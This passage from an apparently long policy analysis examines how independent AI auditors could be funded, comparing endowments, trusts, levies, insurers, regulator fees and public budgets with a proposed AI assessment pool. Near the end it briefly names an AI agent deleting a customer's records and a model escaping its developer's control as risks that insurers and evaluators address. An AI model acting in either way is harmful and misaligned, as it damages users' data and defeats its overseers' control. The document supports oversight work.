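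Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives the verifier a reason to be strict that doesn't depend on who pays. The rule resembles back-checking, but it would work much more slowly. Gujarat's auditors could expect someone to repeat their measurements within weeks, while a verifier might pass unsafe models for years before one of them failed visibly. Developers would also still choose among licensed verifiers, so verifiers would still be under pressure to please them. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar licensing scheme.

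### Whether there will be enough auditors by 2028

MultiState estimated that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build its expertise. The field may need few people. If ten developers each needed a yearly audit as large as METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, at about 28 staff-weeks, the work would take 280 staff-weeks a year, or roughly six people working full-time. If each audit were as large as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, at about 100 staff-weeks, the work would take around 22 people. Even with managers and support staff, finding that many people in a year isn't impossible.

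Finding people who are both expert and independent will be harder. Auditors will have to compete with developers for staff, which has already made recruiting hard for METR. Some evaluators will also have to choose between auditing a company and doing other paid work for it if their audits are to be trusted. Accounting firms have the staff and procedures but little experience with frontier models. The Illinois Act lets them contract technical experts, which would probably bring some of these firms into the market by 2028.

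The European and federal rules both allow for a shortage of auditors. Under the EU's Code, a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator can go ahead without one, and the federal bill's deadline for hiring a verifier doesn't start to run until the government has licensed one with the capacity to take on work. Illinois sets a fixed date and makes no such exception. A developer that can't get a well-qualified auditor in 2028 will have to hire a less qualified one or break the law. Illinois has no licensing body to turn weak applicants away, so the developer will almost certainly find someone willing.

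## Funding arrangements that have lasted

Under the Illinois law, AI auditors will depend on the companies they audit for their fees, as Enron's auditor did. According to premise 5, better ways of paying for independent checks have lasted in other fields and could fund AI oversight.

Studying only the arrangements that lasted would exaggerate how well secure-looking funding protects fact-checkers. Suppose 100 fact-checkers start with such funding, and 3% of those remaining close each year. After 30 years about 40 are left, and anyone who studied only those 40 would find no closures. Nobody seems to have counted the failures, so the best available check is to compare arrangements of the same type that had different outcomes.

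### FactCheck.org's endowment

FactCheck.org lost its Meta contract in 2025, along with Meta's other American partners, but told readers in *Our Partnership with Meta Is Ending* (2025) that it "isn't going anywhere". It belongs to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which the Annenberg Foundation endowed in 1993. FactCheck.org publishes its income in unusual detail, in reports such as *Fiscal Year 2024*.

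| Year to June | Total income | Share from Annenberg sources | Share from Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.38m | 48% | 20% |
| 2023 | $1.55m | 52% | 22% |
| 2024 | $1.83m | 69% | 9% |
| 2025 | $2.65m | 81% | 10% |

Meta paid $258,320 in the last of those years. The policy centre raised its own contribution that year by about $891,000, more than three times Meta's payment. Part of that increase may have replaced a health foundation's grant that ended in June 2024.

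From July to September 2025, the first quarter with no Meta money, FactCheck.org took in about $242,000, compared with $392,000 a year earlier. The loss of Meta's payments accounts for only one-fourth of the drop. Most of the rest came from a smaller endowment payment, and those payments vary so much between quarters that the fall may mean little. In November 2026 FactCheck.org was still publishing, and its year-end appeal had a target of just $75,000, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

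On the measure of concentration used earlier, FactCheck.org's income in its last year with Meta scores about 0.67, above the 0.415 of the imaginary evaluator that would have run out of money in five months. The score overstates the risk here, because FactCheck.org's main funder is its own parent centre, which already has the money. The centre could still decide to spend it on something else, and politicians can affect its finances indirectly through its university. In 2025 Congress raised the tax on rich universities' investment income to as much as 8%.

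An endowment also protects against payment bias. Walter Annenberg, who directed the foundation to create this one, died in 2002, so he cannot react to any verdict. The main drawback of an endowment is how much money it requires. Meta had spent about $100 million on fact-checking by early 2022, an average of about $19 million a year. The same sum in an endowment earning 4% a year after inflation would pay out $4 million a year indefinitely. Platform money also let some fact-checkers grow much faster. Lead Stories, which has reported getting most of its revenue from Meta and TikTok's owner, had an income of $4.5 million in 2021, according to its *Financial Information & Funding Sources*. That was about three times FactCheck.org's income.

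### The Oversight Board's trust

Meta funded its Oversight Board more securely than it funded fact-checkers. It promised $130 million to a trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. According to the Oversight Board, Meta can't take back what it has paid in, and the trustees can spend it only on the Board's work.

Later top-ups were smaller. In 2022, Meta committed $50 million a year for three years, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the next contribution as $30 million, enough to fund operations through 2027. But Rooprai and Singh reported for Reuters that Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. This is a guess, but both could be right if the Board planned to spend $30 million a year, partly from money already in the trust.

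In May 2026 Meta added $13 million to the Oversight Board's funding, which extended it by one year, through 2028. Board co-chair Carozza welcomed this as a renewed commitment (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). But Meta had told Board members that it might stop paying after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. It had already reduced funding significantly in 2026, and staff expected more layoffs. Social Media Today had reported that an earlier round of cuts would reduce the number of cases the Board could hear.

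The trust has still protected the Board from a sudden withdrawal by Meta. Meta's American fact-checkers learned that Meta was dropping them on the day it announced the decision, while the Board has had more than two years' warning. The Board can use that time to look for other work, and one option under discussion is a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

The trust also seems to have protected the Board's freedom to criticise Meta. In April 2025 the Board rebuked Meta for "hastily" dismantling its American fact-checking programme, and in 2026 it criticised the plans for Community Notes. Platformer attributes the possible exit to cost-cutting and automation, not to these criticisms. However, this protection weakens as the trust runs down, because a Board that hopes for a top-up in 2029 has a reason to be tactful in 2028.

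A trust cannot make Meta refer cases or policy questions to the Oversight Board. Those referrals have slowed, and in 2022 Meta withdrew a request for advice about the war in Ukraine.

### Levies

A levy on a whole industry avoids the need for top-ups. One has funded the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, since it was created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. Public companies and brokers must pay, and a public company's share depends on its market value. No company can stop paying because it dislikes an inspection, and most of the money comes from the audit firms' clients rather than the firms the PCAOB inspects.

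Politicians can end the levy, however, and in 2025 they nearly did. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved the PCAOB's work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. The PCAOB survived because the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, ruled that the plan didn't belong in a budget bill, so keeping it would have taken 60 votes instead of a simple majority. Bramwell (2025) noted in *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* that lawmakers could try again.

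The SEC then shrank the PCAOB through ordinary budget cuts. It approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4%, and reduced the chair's pay by 52% (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff over the year, according to Thomson Reuters, which didn't consider the 9.4% reduction a major cut. For 2027, the PCAOB has adopted a budget of $350 million, subject to the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is 12% below 2025, a mild decline given that the House had voted to abolish the organisation.

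The levy has done less to protect the PCAOB's independence. The SEC appoints its members, and in January 2026 it chose a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms, as chair. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' concerns. These changes don't prove bias, and a former auditor knows the work. But an older case shows that audit firms can influence a levy-funded inspector without paying it. KPMG, another of the four largest firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

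Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has ruled on complaints about advertisements since 1962. Since the mid-1970s, advertisers have funded it through a voluntary levy of 0.1% of what they spend on advertising space. The industry adopted the levy after ministers threatened to legislate. A separate body collects the money and doesn't tell the ASA who has paid, so the ASA can't favour its funders.

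British newspapers copied this design when they set up the Press Complaints Commission in 1991, but the Commission failed and closed in 2014. The publisher of the *Daily Express* stopped paying and was out of the system by January 2011. In 2009, the Commission reported that it had found no evidence that phone hacking was continuing at the *News of the World*, and it had to withdraw that report in 2011 as the scandal grew.

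The outcomes most likely differed because companies that refused to pay could escape oversight under the Commission but not under the ASA. Newspapers and broadcasters generally won't run an advertisement that the ASA has banned, even if the advertiser withholds the levy. A newspaper that left the Commission no longer had to pay it or follow its rulings. A voluntary levy on AI developers would be more like the Commission's if a developer that left could also deny evaluators access.

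### Insurers and inspection associations

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has crash-tested cars for decades with money from American motor insurers, whose associations founded it in 1959. Insurers pay less in claims when cars are safer, so they want accurate results. Carmakers can't cut the Institute's budget, so it can publish poor results more easily than a tester that depended on carmakers' fees. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner of a car hits a barrier, and eight of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models got one of the two lowest ratings.

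Insurers could stop paying, but there are many of them, and each can use the results to set its premiums. The Institute can also easily get cars to test, since it can buy them from dealers. Its funders may bias it slightly towards safety measures that reduce claims but cost motorists more than they are worth, though in a safety tester this bias is preferable to leniency.

Insurers also helped to start UL, the American product-testing company. In 1894, fire insurers in Chicago backed a small laboratory run by William Merrill, an electrical engineer, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they had insured. In Germany, after an explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs who owned steam boilers formed an association to inspect and insure them, and it became the first TÜV, according to Tech Policy Press.

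Both systems have lasted well over a century, but they have drifted into an auditee-pays model and now rely mainly on fees from the companies whose products and sites they check. Having thousands of clients makes them hard to close, and they sell their reputation for rigour, but staff at a local office may still fear losing a big client.

In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, one of the successor companies, certified that a mining dam at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people. Emails obtained by Brazilian investigators showed engineers worrying that the mine's owner, Vale, would press them to sign. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. It survived the disaster, so an inspection company's longevity is poor evidence that its judgments are unaffected by who pays it.

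### Fees paid to a regulator

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their drugs. A full application cost about $4.3 million in 2025, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's budget for human drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't go to a more lenient agency if it wants to sell in the United States. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of public money, so Congress can't simply replace its own share with fees.

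Congress has to renew the FDA's drug review fees every five years. In 2022 it did so on the day they were due to expire, and the next deadline is September 2027. The drug industry lobbies for renewal because a lapse would delay new drugs, and the fees have never lapsed for long enough to stop reviews.

The main worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Drug review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017 (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020). Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and difficult applications may also be the ones that take until the deadline.

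Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews in the fees' first decade gave patients between 140,000 and 310,000 extra years of life through earlier access to drugs. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years of life lost. On those figures, the fees did more good than harm, even if they biased the FDA towards speed.

An AI regulator that charged for testing would probably face the same pressure, because developers compete over release dates. Faster testing might also be harder to justify for AI, since a month's delay in releasing a model rarely causes deaths the way a delayed cancer drug can.

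### Public budgets

Public funding had different outcomes for two offices set up to serve the US Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited federal spending since 1921. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised members on science and technology from the early 1970s. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, they cut the GAO's budget by about a quarter and eliminated the OTA's. The OTA closed in 1995, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

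The OTA cost only about $22 million a year, so the savings hardly explain the choice. The GAO was larger, had its own legal powers to obtain records, and did work that almost every committee used. Its head serves a single 15-year term and can't seek reappointment, which protects the GAO against bias but not against budget cuts. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget almost in half, though Congress didn't adopt the cut.

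Funding that bypasses the yearly budget can still stop if the agency's head declines to request it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which Congress arranged to protect the bureau from hostile budget decisions. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a presidential appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Congress then nearly halved the maximum the bureau could draw.

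### A pooled fund for AI

The AI Assessment Fund, proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, would begin without the legal power that lets public bodies collect levies. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and philanthropists could also contribute to the fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Under the proposal, assessors who work with a single company would also rotate and have a protected way to report interference.

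The Gujarat experiment also took the choice of assessor away from the company, so there is some evidence for this design. By the proposal's figures, companies' capital spending in 2025 ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so a contribution of 0.05% would have been between $9.5 million and $50 million. Spending has since grown sharply, and Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives four companies' planned spending.

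| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | 0.05% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220bn | $110m |
| Alphabet | up to $205bn | $102.5m |
| Microsoft | about $170bn | $85m |
| Meta | up to $145bn | $72.5m |
| All four | up to $740bn | $370m |

These contributions would slightly exceed the PCAOB's budget for 2027. They are upper estimates, because the spending includes things unrelated to general-purpose AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But the fund could do a lot with much less money. A rate of 0.01% would bring in up to $74 million a year, slightly more than METR raised in its record six months.

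A levy on capital spending, though, would collect comparatively little from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that most need evaluating, because they rent much of their computing power from other companies. Basing the levy on the computing power a developer uses, whether it owns or rents the machines, would be fairer. Either version would raise less money in a slump, so the fund would need large reserves.

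The more basic objection is that companies can abandon a voluntary pool. A company that leaves keeps much of the benefit, because the others' payments still make the industry look more trustworthy. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a model of this problem for AI benchmarks. A private producer bears the full cost of keeping a benchmark accurate but captures only a fraction of its value to society. If that fraction is a fifth, the producer stops spending when another dollar would still yield five dollars of value to society. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding how much to give to a common pool. (Underinvestment follows from the model's assumptions, so the model explains the problem but doesn't measure it.)

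Developers could make the pool more stable by paying several years' contributions in advance into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did for the Oversight Board, so that assessors would have time to adapt if a company left. Governments could also make the levy compulsory, perhaps after first threatening to. Britain got its advertising levy through a threat of compulsion.

The AI Safety Fund, linked to the Frontier Model Forum, is the nearest thing to such a pool so far. It started in 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, and makes grants for safety research. Under the proposed formula, Microsoft alone would pay more than eight times that amount every year. The fund is a precedent for rivals giving money jointly, but it is too small and too young to show that they would keep doing so.

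The AI Safety Fund also shows how hard it is to keep a pooled fund independent of its contributors. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, originally ran the fund, an arrangement that Tech Policy Press cites as a model. The Forum, whose members are the developers, later took over management. A body that pays auditors would need rules to stop its contributors from taking over its management too.

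A pool wouldn't give its assessors access either. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had authority only over the design never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the projects are very different from an audit of OpenAI, but an assessor with guaranteed pay and no guaranteed access would be in a similar position.

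### Insurance for AI risks

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators are especially worth considering as payers, since insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Two contributors to their paper are from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up with an obvious interest in the idea. Still, the paper doesn't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because evidence on the alternatives is limited.

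Motor insurance works partly because car crashes are common and mostly unrelated. An insurer covering a million drivers, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim in a year, expects to pay $100 million, with a standard deviation of only about $1 million, so it can set a reliable price. If it instead covers a single AI developer with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in a year, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the standard deviation is nearly $1 billion, and if the damage occurs, the insurer owes a hundred times what it expected.

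It also can't estimate the 1% from past claims if no such disaster has happened yet. Insurers may reasonably prefer to exclude the risk, and some have asked regulators to let them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and require explicit cover in public contracts. If insurers exclude AI, they will have no reason to pay for audits.

Nuclear power offers a partial way around this problem. American law limits plant operators' liability and spreads the cost of a very large accident across the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up and funded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect their insurance premiums. The arrangement has lasted more than 45 years, but the institute keeps its plant ratings confidential, so they are less useful to the public than crash-test scores.

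For AI, insurers are more likely to pay for checks on common, moderate harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, because these produce claims that an insurer can count. A model escaping its developer's control would be closer to the $10 billion case, and that risk is the main subject of METR's and Apollo's work inside the companies.

### Public money for AI evaluation

Governments can pay for checks on rare disasters without having to price them. Esposito and Zhang call for sustained public or quasi-public investment in evaluation. They argue that test questions become less useful as models learn to answer them, and that replacements cost more as models approach the abilities of human experts. If they are right, a single large grant can't buy a lasting set of tests, so the length of funding matters at least as much as its size.

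A multi-year commitment would help an evaluator hire, and one that ran past the next election would be harder for a new government to cancel quietly, though most governments could still cancel it. Britain's AI Security Institute, with about £66 million a year, has more money than most evaluators but depends on ministers' priorities, and the end of USAID showed how quickly an established funder can disappear. A government that is promoting its own AI industry may also want reassuring results. Giving the head of the institute a fixed term, as the head of the GAO has, would reduce that pressure, and donations to separate evaluators would allow others to continue the work if the institute closed.

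### How well the models fit AI

Premise 5's claim about durability is broadly true. Several arrangements have supported independent checks for decades, though some did little to prevent bias and others closely resembled arrangements that failed. They suit AI less well, mainly because of access. The PCAOB, the FDA and the GAO can demand records by law. FactCheck.org, the ASA and the crash-testers can examine claims, advertisements and cars that anyone can see or buy. Of the checkers in the table below, the Oversight Board depends most on one company's cooperation and has the least certain future. An AI evaluator that wants to study unreleased models is in much the same position unless a law gives it a right of access.

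| Arrangement | Running since | Who can stop the money | Protection against fragility | Protection against bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment (FactCheck.org) | 2003 | Its parent centre | Strong | Strong |
| Irrevocable trust (Oversight Board) | 2019 | Meta, once the trust runs out | Good, but temporary | Good until a top-up is due |
| Compulsory levy (PCAOB) | 2002 | Congress; the SEC can cut it | Good | Moderate |
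| Voluntary levy (ASA) | Mid-1970s | Advertisers | Moderate; the press version failed | Good |
| Insurers (highway safety institute) | 1959 | Insurers acting together | Good | Good |
| User fees (FDA) | 1992 | Congress, every five years | Good | Moderate; favours speed |
| Public budget (GAO) | 1921 | Congress, every year | Moderate; the OTA closed | Good |
| Voluntary AI pool (proposed) | Not started | Any contributor, for its own share | Weak without advance payment | Good if contributors can't choose assessors |
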